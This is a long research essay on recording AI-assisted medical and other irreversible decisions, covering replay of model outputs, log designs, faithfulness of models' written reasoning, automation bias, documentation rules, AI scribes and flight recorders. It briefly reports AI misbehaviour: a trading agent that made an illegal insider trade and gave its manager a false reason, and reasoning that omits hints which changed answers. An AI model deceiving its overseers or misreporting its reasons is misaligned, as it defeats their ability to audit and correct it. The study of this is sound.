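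*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at a San Diego hospital, where a language model read patients' files and answered questions for a report on the quality of sepsis care. The hospital put each question to the model several times and took the majority answer. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4 per cent of the time on average. They agreed 100 per cent of the time on whether the patient was pregnant and 98.9 per cent on whether they had refused treatment, which a file usually states outright. Agreement fell to 88.4 per cent on severe sepsis and 86.4 per cent on infection, where the model had to interpret free text. These figures include the effects of ordinary random sampling as well as rounding. Whether a woman would have accepted severe disability is surely closer to the questions that need interpretation.

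Engineers can remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software so that it always added numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The rewritten software was slower. In a separate test, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this fix in free software that a hospital could run itself. One remaining source of variation is the cache, where a server keeps calculations for text it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies how answers diverge when the server reuses these calculations, even if it handles only one request at a time. It also cites research in which changing only the serving software moved models' test scores by up to 16.6 points.

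The simplest arrangement is a model on the hospital's own machine that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) observed that such a model replays exactly. Customers of a shared service have less control, and may not be able to set a temperature at all on some of the newest models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI has offered a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps customers notice when something behind the service has changed. It also reports OpenAI's warning that identical requests may still give slightly different answers.

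### What a failed replay can still show

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out that when a replay gives a different answer, an auditor cannot tell whether the cause is random variation, a changed model or a changed input. The remedy is to record the model version and the full input, and to run the system many times.

If an investigator runs the file summary 100 times and gets "unacceptable" in 55 runs, the summary in the hospital's log was a normal result, but the doctor who relied on it could almost as easily have read "hard". The investigator should know how much the wording varies, which a single replay would not show. If "unacceptable" never appears in 100 runs, either something has changed since the decision or the log entry is wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* takes a similar approach, reporting how often a replay matches instead of guaranteeing that it will.

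Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem in another way. They feed the recorded text into a trusted copy of the model and check whether that copy would have chosen each token with the same seed. Because the copy doesn't write the text again, an early difference can't throw off everything that follows. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched, and the method needed only 300 tokens to detect almost without error that a provider had used a cheaper version with heavily rounded weights.

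A court may care more about this test than about exact repetition, because the test helps show whether the stated model produced the text in the file. A whole summary that someone invented after the patient's death would probably fail. A one-word change is much harder to detect, since a single token seldom provides enough evidence. The test can be run only if somebody recorded the seed.

### Retired models and the cost of keeping them

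Families may sue years after a death, when the provider has already replaced the model. According to *NovaFabric*, rerunning a request on a provider's service even a month later is "a new experiment". Replaying a request years later requires a stored copy of the weights.

A model's weights can fit on one ordinary hard drive. The open models that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested for a different purpose have between 7 billion and 685 billion weights, and anyone can download them. At two bytes per weight, the smallest needs 14 gigabytes and the largest about 1.4 terabytes. The hospital needs only one copy of each version, however many patients it used that version for. Running the copy after ten years will be harder than storing it, because running it also requires compatible software and processors.

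With a closed model, the hospital never receives the weights, so it cannot store them. It can ask the provider to agree in the contract to keep each version and run it for an investigation, or it can choose an open model for these decisions. An open model may be somewhat less capable, but if the task is to summarise a file for a decision about life support, being able to test the summary afterwards seems worth a modest loss of quality.

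A hospital could also save the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing each token. Saving them in full is impractical. A model with 80 layers that passes 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next, at two bytes a number, produces about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 6.6 gigabytes for one patient's file of 5,000 tokens. Compressed fingerprints of the activations take only 5 to 20 bytes per token, according to Karvonen and colleagues, so the same file would need at most 100 kilobytes.

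These fingerprints can help show which version of a model ran, but they can't prove that the model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could make up a summary, feed it through the real model and save the resulting fingerprints, which would match perfectly. A coroner also couldn't learn from raw activations why the model produced one word rather than another. Most hospitals would do better to spend the money on storing the weights.

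The full text of the input and the output should be stored so that it can be read without the model. If the provider withdraws the model, a hospital that kept both texts can no longer rerun it but still knows what the doctors read. A hospital that saved only the settings, expecting to regenerate the summary when someone asked, may be unable to recover it.

### The model's written reasoning as evidence

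Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This looks like the ideal explanation to keep on file because it seems to record the model's reasons at the time. Researchers can test whether these are the real reasons.

The usual test is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning gives the hint as a reason. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

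Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. When the hint invited the model to please the user by agreeing, the overall rate was only 53.9 per cent.

The figures depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The tests used exam questions, and newer models may do better or worse. Still, even the best of the twelve models failed to acknowledge the hint in about one case in ten, and a reader cannot identify those cases from the reasoning alone.

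It also matters which text the hospital keeps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for mentions of a hint in both the reasoning and the final answer, across 10,506 cases in which the hint had changed the answer.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who had kept only the final answers would have found a mention of the hint in about 33 per cent of these cases. With the reasoning as well, the figure rises to 88 per cent. (This is more generous than Young's main measure, because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.)

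Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise the patient's old letters and adds, "I gather she would never have accepted disability." The model's summary uses the word "unacceptable", and its reasoning cites only the letters. If the hospital kept the full input, an investigator can read the doctor's remark even though the reasoning omits it. With a working copy of the model, the investigator could also run the request 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. If "unacceptable" appeared in 80 runs with the remark and 30 without it, that would be good evidence that the remark affected the wording. Investigators can use the model's written reasoning to help decide what to test in this way, but they still need to run the test.

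Designs differ on whether a log should include the AI's reasoning. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) deliberately leave it out of *Agent Flight Recorder*, their design for recording what AI agents do. They argue that the form of reasoning varies between providers and versions, that logging it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. Noori and colleagues make reasoning optional in their log for medical AI.

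The case for keeping the model's reasoning is stronger when the decision is about someone who can't testify. Reasoning varies between models, which is a reason not to compare one model's text with another's, but a coroner wants to read the text from a single case. Keeping it raises privacy concerns, though the input already contains the same patient's letters. The most serious obstacle is a contractual ban, and a hospital should check for one before buying the system.

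The greater danger is that people will believe the model's stated reasoning. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a trading agent made an illegal insider trade and gave its manager a false reason for it. The paper says that an agent's rationale "is not a record of why it acted". The file should therefore label the reasoning as text that the model produced, and nobody should copy it into the patient's chart as the reason for a decision.

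### What published log designs leave out

Several research groups have proposed standard lists of what to log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one that follows a model from training through approval to daily use. Every entry has the same core fields: an identifier and time, the system and the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a space for details, and codes that reveal later tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* records each action an agent takes. Noori and colleagues' MedLog creates a record each time a medical AI system runs.

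Some entries hold a hash in place of the text. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text, and altering the text changes the code.

| | Ojewale and colleagues | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Noori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the decision | No core field | No field | Patient or claim identifier, where one applies |
| System that ran | Identifiers for model, dataset and deployment; separate entries for settings | Hashes of the agent's program and tools | Model and version, with links to its documentation |
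| Input | Hash or shortened version, with a pointer to fuller logs | Sources retrieved, with hashes; earlier tool outputs | Prompts and instructions, or identifiers for large files |
| Output | Hash, with an optional short preview | Action proposed, command run | Text, score or advice meant for people |
| Written reasoning | No core field | Excluded on purpose | Optional |
| Human part | Who approved the system or waived a rule | Who approved the action, what they saw and when | Who used the system; any feedback |
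| What followed | Incidents and repairs | Effects of the action | Treatment given and patient outcome, where feasible |

Only MedLog has a place for the person the output is about. The other two were designed mostly to trace faults in systems, though Ojewale and colleagues allow each sector to add required fields. Under their core design, a lawyer could establish which version of the model the hospital was using on the day a patient died, and who had approved it. But to find the output about that patient, she would need another record linking the patient to the entry. Any log of these decisions should require an identifier for the subject.

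None of the three includes the random seed for each answer among its main fields, although a log could hold it under settings or details. Without the seed, checking the recorded text against a trusted copy would be a much weaker test.

The preference for hashes causes a more serious problem. Ojewale and colleagues want logs to contain as little personal information as possible, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that stores only hashes of prompts and responses unless the user asks for the full text. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy of a letter is genuine, but it can't restore the letter if every copy is lost. In Beth's case, the insurer's log could contain a hash of the form that said "walks 50 metres", but her son couldn't recover those words from it.

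Hashes may not even protect privacy. If a log stored a plain hash of the twelve codes in the Amsterdam tool, a computer could try all 124,416 combinations in about a second and find the one that matched. For irreversible decisions, it makes more sense to keep the full text, encrypted and under strict control, alongside its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* already works roughly like this. It stores the contents of each event separately, and the operator can give an auditor the keys to only the events under investigation.

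The log should also keep the output exactly as the model wrote it, before any other software interprets it. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a program that read a model's answer and recorded one of several permitted decisions. When it found no permitted decision in the answer, it recorded a default, "investigate" in one task and "quarantine" in another. The saved records don't distinguish these defaults from decisions the model made. In a hospital, similar software could enter "most likely unacceptable" because it failed to read a summary, and the log would look normal.

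When the data reached the system also matters, and MedLog records it. At a hospital in Bern, Noori and colleagues used MedLog to study a model that warns of heart and lung failure in intensive care. The model predicted lower risk the longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside could not have seen this pattern. A reviewer of a single death might see a low score and conclude that the doctors had no warning, unless the log also showed that the blood results were a day old.

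Such logs can grow large. The Bern trial produced 223,840 records for 212 patients in 114 days, or more than 1,000 per patient. Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals save space by keeping detailed traces only for a sample of cases or for those that meet some test of risk. Sampling is a good way to measure a model's overall performance, but if a hospital keeps detailed traces of one case in ten, nine out of ten patients who die will have none. Decisions to withdraw life support are rare compared with automatic alerts, so a hospital can keep detailed traces of all of them without using much more storage.

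Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping MedLog separate from the legal medical record, to limit how many people see sensitive material. But a family who asked for the patient's chart might then receive every clinical note and never learn that the log existed. A line in the chart recording that an AI system ran, with the number of its log entry, would solve this without exposing the contents.

Specifying which fields to record does not guarantee that every event reaches the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the entries it receives but does not ensure that it receives all of them. One safeguard is to compare the log with records from a different source. For trading, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes that each record include the completed trade as the broker or the blockchain confirmed it. A hospital could compare the AI system's log with the ventilator's,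 which shows when someone switched the machine off. If a ventilator stopped at 16:50 and the AI system's log is blank for that day, either the doctors decided without the system or an entry is missing, and someone should check which.

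## What to record about the people who decided

If the AI log for the ventilated patient has no gaps, a coroner can see that the tool displayed 64 per cent for withdrawing treatment at 14:03:06, and can recompute the figure. But the log doesn't show whether Dr A studied the screen or only glanced at it, what a nurse had told her at lunch, or whether she had already decided at the bedside that morning. It also doesn't show whether she would have withdrawn treatment without the tool.

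Better sensors would fill only some of these gaps. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward. For each of six simulated patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. Those 19 looked at dangerous recommendations 37 per cent more often than at safe ones, but paid no extra attention to the system's explanations, the chart or the monitor. The researchers couldn't tell from the eye tracking why doctors had accepted or rejected a dose.

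### How often people follow wrong advice

If doctors reliably caught an AI system's mistakes, it would matter less whether the output swayed Dr A. In the mock ward, doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the dangerous recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. But the dangerous doses were extreme, the doctors were not in a hurry, and the researchers had warned them that the system had not yet been tested on new patients.

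Doctors seem to do worse when the AI's mistakes look plausible. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians scored an average of 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent. About 70 per cent of the physicians chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

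*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones. A hospital would probably not tolerate a product that was wrong so often, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

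Effort matters as well as experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

These results differ so much that a coroner can't use an average to work out how Dr A reacted to the screen that afternoon. But some of the conditions that made a difference are easy to record, including how experienced she was and how much work it took to disagree with the software.

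### What doctors must write when they limit treatment

Sweden has detailed rules on this. According to Piscator, Ekestam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of adherence to national regulations for documentation*, the National Board of Health and Welfare requires a doctor who limits life-sustaining treatment to document six things:

1. the grounds for the decision
2. consultation with another licensed healthcare professional
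3. dialogue with the patient, or the reason there was none
4. communication with the patient's family
5. the patient's view
6. the family's view

Danish practice emphasizes the doctor's reasons. *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* (Ankerstjerne, Fenger and colleagues, 2026) describes the electronic chart at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, which has a "Level of treatment" field that anyone opening the file sees at once. A doctor who uses the field to restrict treatment must also write a note explaining why. The researchers read the charts of 694 neurological intensive care patients. Doctors had withheld further treatment from 50 of them, and the researchers couldn't establish the main reason for 8 of these. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from another 124, nearly all of whom died within 30 days. The main reason was the original neurological injury in 119 of these cases and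 unclear in only one. Recording the injury as the reason shows why the doctors expected a bad outcome, but not who judged that outcome unacceptable for the patient, or on what evidence.

English courts have focused on whether doctors consult the patient or carers. In *Tracey* (2014) the Court of Appeal held that doctors must normally involve a patient before deciding not to attempt resuscitation, and in *Winspear* (2015) the High Court applied similar reasoning to the carers of a man who lacked capacity. A hospital accused of breaching this duty will want a record showing that someone consulted the patient or carers.

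None of the six Swedish headings mentions AI. Dr A could cover them all by adding little more to her short note than that the patient was unconscious and what the family thought. The note would then comply, but a reader still wouldn't know that an AI tool had been on the screen.

Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* that when a prediction about a particular patient contributes to a decision, the record should identify the output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and how the clinician interpreted it. If the system ranked the possible treatments, the record should also describe how the ranking influenced the decision. Dr A can easily supply most of this, but describing the ranking's influence is harder because she would have to report what she would have done without the tool, and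 she may not know.

Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026), in *The PALLI-AI Framework*, tried out a 22-item checklist on four published studies of AI tools for dying patients. None of the four studies reported who would be accountable for the tool's part in a decision, or who would govern the data of patients who had died.

### A form that nobody could sign incomplete

Doctors don't always follow rules about what to record. At Capio St. Göran's Hospital in Stockholm, Piscator and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen records from 2022 against the Swedish requirements and found that one complied in full. The form used at the time required only the doctor's name, the date and the time. In June 2023 the hospital introduced a digital form with headings based on the regulations, which a doctor couldn't sign until every compulsory field contained something. The hospital also gave each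 department a lecture of 20 to 30 minutes and published a new protocol. The researchers then checked 98 records from the last three months of 2023.

| Documented | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for the decision | 99% | 97% |
| Consultation with another professional | 65% | 89% |
| Dialogue with the patient, or why there was none | 24% | 89% |
| Information to the family, or why there was none | 23% | 74% |
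| The patient's view | 14% | 86% |
| The family's view | 4% | 70% |
| All requirements | 1% | 63% |

Before the change, doctors almost always wrote down why they had limited treatment but rarely wrote down what the patient or family thought. A doctor could have explained those reasons later anyway, but only the patient and her relatives could have said what they thought, and the records usually left that out.

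This is an impressive improvement for a new form and a short lecture. But a completed form is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software accepted a single character in a compulsory free-text field. A doctor could type a full stop and sign. The researchers counted an answer only if it was relevant to its heading, which is presumably why compliance reached only 63 per cent even though nobody could leave a compulsory field blank.

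The researchers counted a record as compliant on the patient's view if it gave that view or explained why nobody had spoken with her. An entry such as "on a ventilator, cannot communicate" would pass. The rise from 14 to 86 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 86 per cent of the later records contain a patient's opinion. For patients who can't speak, the form may record nothing about what they wanted.

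Piscator and colleagues acknowledge that their study also could not show whether doctors were having better conversations or only documenting them better. Documentation can improve without the conversations improving. *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions in Hospitalized Patients* reports a randomised trial of a programme meant to prompt talks about what seriously ill patients wanted from their care. Such talks appeared in the charts of 16 of the 75 patients in the programme and 6 of the 75 outside it. But when the researchers asked the patients or their representatives, 30 of 66 in the programme remembered a talk, compared with 36 of 66 outside it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The programme seems to have changed what doctors wrote more than what they did. The figures also suggest that charts miss many conversations.

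The Stockholm results also come from one hospital, and the researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted. They can't tell how much of it came from the form and how much from the lecture, though they think most came from the form. Nearly all the decisions were orders not to attempt resuscitation, and only one of the 4,531 decisions in 2022 came from the intensive care unit. The study therefore offers little direct evidence about decisions to switch off a ventilator, when a doctor may have more time to write and more reason to word the record carefully.

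Even a long note can omit what a reviewer needs. *How well do documented goals-of-care discussions for patients with stage IV cancer* examined the charts of 492 patients in hospital and found documented discussions for 206. The documentation included the patient's goals and values in 83 per cent of cases, but a prognosis in only 22 per cent. Someone reading a note without a prognosis would know what the patient hoped for, but not what she believed her chances were when she said it.

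### Checking the note against a recording

A few research teams have compared what doctors wrote with a recording of the same encounter. In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 ward-round visits to surgical patients at two Australian hospitals. Of 1,230 points that mattered directly to the patient's progress, the notes left out 28.3 per cent and got 4.1 per cent wrong. One patient said "I still feel nauseous", but the note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". Accuracy ranged from 35.5 to 88.9 per cent depending on which junior doctor was writing.

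Treloar and colleagues classed spoken reasoning, unlike the final decision, as a minor point because omitting it would do the patient little or no harm. The notes omitted 40.6 per cent of minor points. This is a sensible priority for a ward team that needs to know which drain to remove, but a coroner can usually see the outcome and needs a record of the reasoning behind it.

Notes also contain things that nobody said or did during the visit. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 visits to clinics for US veterans. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. The researchers suspect templates, which insert standard text that a busy doctor may not check. They also cite an earlier study in which actors posing as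 patients secretly recorded 105 visits. The doctors failed to document 455 findings and falsely documented 181.

For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine trainee doctors through 180 encounters in emergency care. Using what they saw and audio recordings, the researchers could confirm only 38.5 per cent of the symptom groups the doctors had charted asking about, and 53.2 per cent of the body systems they had charted examining. An unconfirmed entry isn't necessarily false, because a doctor can notice a rash or a limp without visibly examining the patient.

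These were not end-of-life decisions, and many of the patients could have corrected their own notes, which the ventilated patient can't do. For ordinary visits, Weiner and colleagues suggest an easy safeguard: the clinician repeats back what the patient has said. Dr A could do the same at the family meeting. If she said, "I've understood that your mother would not have accepted severe disability," the daughter could reply that her mother had dreaded a nursing home but had never said she wouldn't accept severe disability.

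Who raises a subject also affects whether it is recorded. In the visits Weiner and colleagues studied, 92 per cent of the notes covered the psychosocial issues that clinicians had raised, but only 45 per cent covered those that patients had raised. A note may therefore omit a daughter's unprompted remark about her mother's faith or fears.

### AI scribes and the deleted recording

An AI scribe records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. One US organisation planned to introduce such a tool in 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices (Gerke and Simon, 2025, *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*).

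Scribes could fix some of the problems above, since software doesn't get tired or distracted during a ward round. But they also make the note less the clinician's own account. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* cites a study of dermatologists whose notes grew by 30 to 50 words while the part they wrote themselves shrank by nearly half. Only one of the six studies in that review set out to test accuracy. Its notes scored 48 out of 50 on average, and a check of 35 of them found a "few" invented statements, with no exact count given. If a lawyer asks Dr A why she wrote "unacceptable", she may have to answer that the scribe chose the word and she didn't change it.

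Only the recording can settle such a question. Gerke and Simon discuss destroying it to protect privacy and keeping only a transcript without names. They warn that if nobody checks the transcript before the recording is destroyed, doctors will have to rely on memory to find its errors. If the scribe missed the word "never" when the daughter said that her mother "never told us she would rather die", the transcript would reverse her meaning. The draft note would repeat the error, and a reviewer would take the match between the two as confirmation. Anyone with the audio could quickly hear the mistake.

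Audio also preserves a long silence before "yes" and helps to establish which relative was speaking. Keeping the audio matters more where the software is least accurate. Gerke and Simon note that AI scribes can be inaccurate with strong accents if their developers trained them on too narrow a range of speech.

Recording can also discourage people from speaking openly. In the case Gerke and Simon discuss, a patient wants to ask about using cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms but doesn't want the conversation recorded. The doctor pressures the patient to agree. The patient gives in, and then says there are no further questions. At a recorded family meeting, a daughter might likewise say nothing about her money worries. Families should be free to refuse recording, and a hospital that respects a refusal can still read its note back to them.

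If there is a recording, the hospital should keep the audio, the transcript, the scribe's draft and the signed note as four separate items. The differences between the draft and the signed note are the best evidence of how closely the doctor checked the draft. The draft also matters because the scribe is an AI system too, and it may be the only one involved in a decision if the doctors acted on its account of the patient's wishes.

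### Writing down the human view first

To find out whether an AI output changed someone's mind, a hospital needs to know what she thought beforehand. Festor and colleagues could measure this because they had each doctor's doses from before and after the advice. They used a standard formula:

influence = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

If a doctor first plans to give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the system recommends 200 and she settles on 150, the influence is 50/100, or 0.5. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it scores 1. The researchers found no significant difference in influence between safe and dangerous advice, although the doctors said they would stop most of the dangerous doses. So a doctor may reject a recommendation and still move her own dose towards it, perhaps without noticing or recording it.

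Several researchers have therefore studied having clinicians commit to a view before they see the AI output. For a decision about life support, the entry could be very short. Before the result appeared, Dr A would choose between continuing, a one-week trial and withdrawal, rate her confidence from 1 to 10 and give her main reason in a sentence. If she had written "trial, 6, lungs may still improve" at 14:01 and ordered withdrawal at 16:45, a reviewer would know that something had changed her mind. It might have been the tool or the family meeting, and the reviewer could ask her which. If she had instead written "withdraw, 9", the tool probably made little difference.

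Having doctors write down their own answers before they use AI doesn't seem to make decisions much worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to use a version of GPT-4 either from the start of a case or only after writing down their own answers. The AI-first group scored 85 per cent on average and the doctor-first group 82 per cent, a difference that wasn't significant, while doctors without AI scored 75 per cent. Because the doctor-first group had recorded their first answers, the researchers could also see how using the AI changed them. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

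On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better than the doctor-first group. This may be partly due to the model, which read the doctors' answers before giving its own, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of doctor-first cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses reappeared in the model's list 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the model hadn't seen them. A hospital should therefore store the doctor's first view where the AI system can't read it. Otherwise the system may repeat that view, and the doctor may mistake it for an independent opinion.

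Even independent agreement can mislead. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment with pathologists who estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When the AI advice matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, which the researchers call "false confirmation". The influence formula can't measure this effect, because it divides by zero when the advice equals the first choice. If a record shows "withdraw" both before and after the tool ran, the tool may still have had an effect by stopping Dr A from looking further. A second confidence rating after the output would help, because it would show a jump from 5 to 9.

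Patients may prefer this sequence too. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports vignette experiments in which participants' aversion to AI that helped with a diagnosis disappeared when the physician had formed an independent judgement first.

The main objection is that doctors will write their records with lawyers in mind. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, once without AI and three times with AI suggestions that the researchers had made up. In eight cases, the researchers falsely labelled a healthy patient's X-ray abnormal. Without AI, the radiologists asked for an unnecessary scan in 51.4 per cent of readings of these eight X-rays. With the false label, this rose to 80.5 per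 cent if they believed the AI result would be deleted and to 86.0 per cent if they believed it would stay on file. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

This was a pilot with five usable participants and no real legal risk, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Taken at face value, keeping the result added 5.5 percentage points to an error rate that the wrong advice had already raised by 29 points. Deleting AI results would therefore remove a small part of the problem but destroy all of the evidence about the rest. Keeping them does put pressure on doctors, though, and in a decision about life support it would push them towards the choice that, according to the tool, most of their colleagues would make.

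Recording a doctor's first view before they see the AI result might relieve some of that pressure. Penn State describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI result already there, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The second approach also involved an extra reading, so the jurors may have been rewarding the effort and not the order. The study can't predict what real juries will do (AJMC, 2026). Still, doctors who expect jurors to react this way have a reason to record a first view willingly.

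Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when told how often the AI's "normal" results were wrong. This supports Koliou and colleagues' proposal to record an output's limitations, since a doctor who disagrees with the tool looks more reasonable if the file shows how often it is wrong.

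The other danger is that entering a first view becomes a ritual. If the software hides the result until Dr A enters one, she can pick an option at random, much as a Stockholm doctor could type a full stop. Short questions make this less tempting, and so does asking them only before irreversible decisions. A hospital can also check for first views that are worthless as evidence, such as when a doctor's last 50 all read "continue, 5", or when she enters each one two seconds before opening the result. It is better to find this out before a patient's family relies on one.

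Sometimes the person deciding has no settled opinion to record from before the AI was involved. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that makes suggestions during the consultation, while the physician is still asking questions and forming hypotheses. A log can show when each suggestion appeared, but the physician never forms a settled opinion independently of the AI.

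The analyst in the Airwars story raises a similar difficulty, because he looks at the man only because the system has rated him seven out of ten, and so can't have had an earlier view. An army could show him the evidence without the rating, ask for his own number, and then reveal the seven. He would still know that the system had picked the man out for some reason, and he would need more than three minutes. Beth's insurer could similarly have a reviewer read the physiotherapist's notes and estimate her discharge date before seeing the program's figure of seventeen days.

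## Flight recorders and how far the comparison holds

A clinician's first view is useful to a reviewer only if she enters it honestly. Flight recorders on airliners avoid much of this problem because they record the flight whether or not the crew cooperates. Designers of AI logs often take them as a model, and *Agent Flight Recorder* borrows their name. But aviation's recordings are useful partly because rules govern who collects them, who may hear them and for what purpose, and hospitals, insurers and armies have few equivalent rules.

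### What the recorders capture and how they survive

A large airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. New aircraft must record at least 88 of these, and some recorders store more than 1,000, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. The cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' voices, radio calls and other sounds. Investigators can often use these sounds to work out how fast the engines were turning or when the landing gear came down.

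The data recorder produces a log, and the voice recorder produces audio. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) forms a committee to transcribe the audio. Its members usually come from the NTSB, the Federal Aviation Administration, the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, so people with conflicting interests hear the same audio before an official transcript exists. The committee doesn't usually include passengers' families. A hospital could do better by letting a relative check the transcript of a family meeting.

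*Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) explains that early recorders often didn't survive crashes because most of them sat near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where fire and impact ruined the recordings. The FAA later made airlines move them towards the tail and raised the crash test from 100 to 1,000 times the force of gravity. Today's recorders can withstand 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds, 1,100°C for half an hour and the water pressure at 20,000 feet. A hospital's log doesn't need a steel case, but it's easy to repeat the early mistake by keeping the log on the same server as the AI system, where one fault can destroy both.

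Recorders also stop when they lose power. In 1998 the crew of Swissair flight 111 reported smoke in the cockpit. Both recorders stopped nearly six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board.

As long as flight recorders have power, what they record doesn't depend on what the crew remember, understand or admit. If a pilot wrongly believes he was flying at the right speed, the recorder still has the actual speed. But audio doesn't show where a pilot was looking, and the AI log in the ventilator example has the same gap. The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* notes that the board has long asked for cockpit cameras and that the FAA has not required them, citing privacy, security and cost among other concerns.

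### The two-hour loop

Voice recorders became compulsory on US airliners in 1966 and at first kept only the last 30 minutes of sound. Later ones kept two hours. When the memory is full, the recorder records over the oldest sound. In a bad crash this does little harm, because the loss of power stops the recorder and preserves the end of the flight. After a less serious event the aircraft still has power, so the recorder keeps running until someone pulls a circuit breaker.

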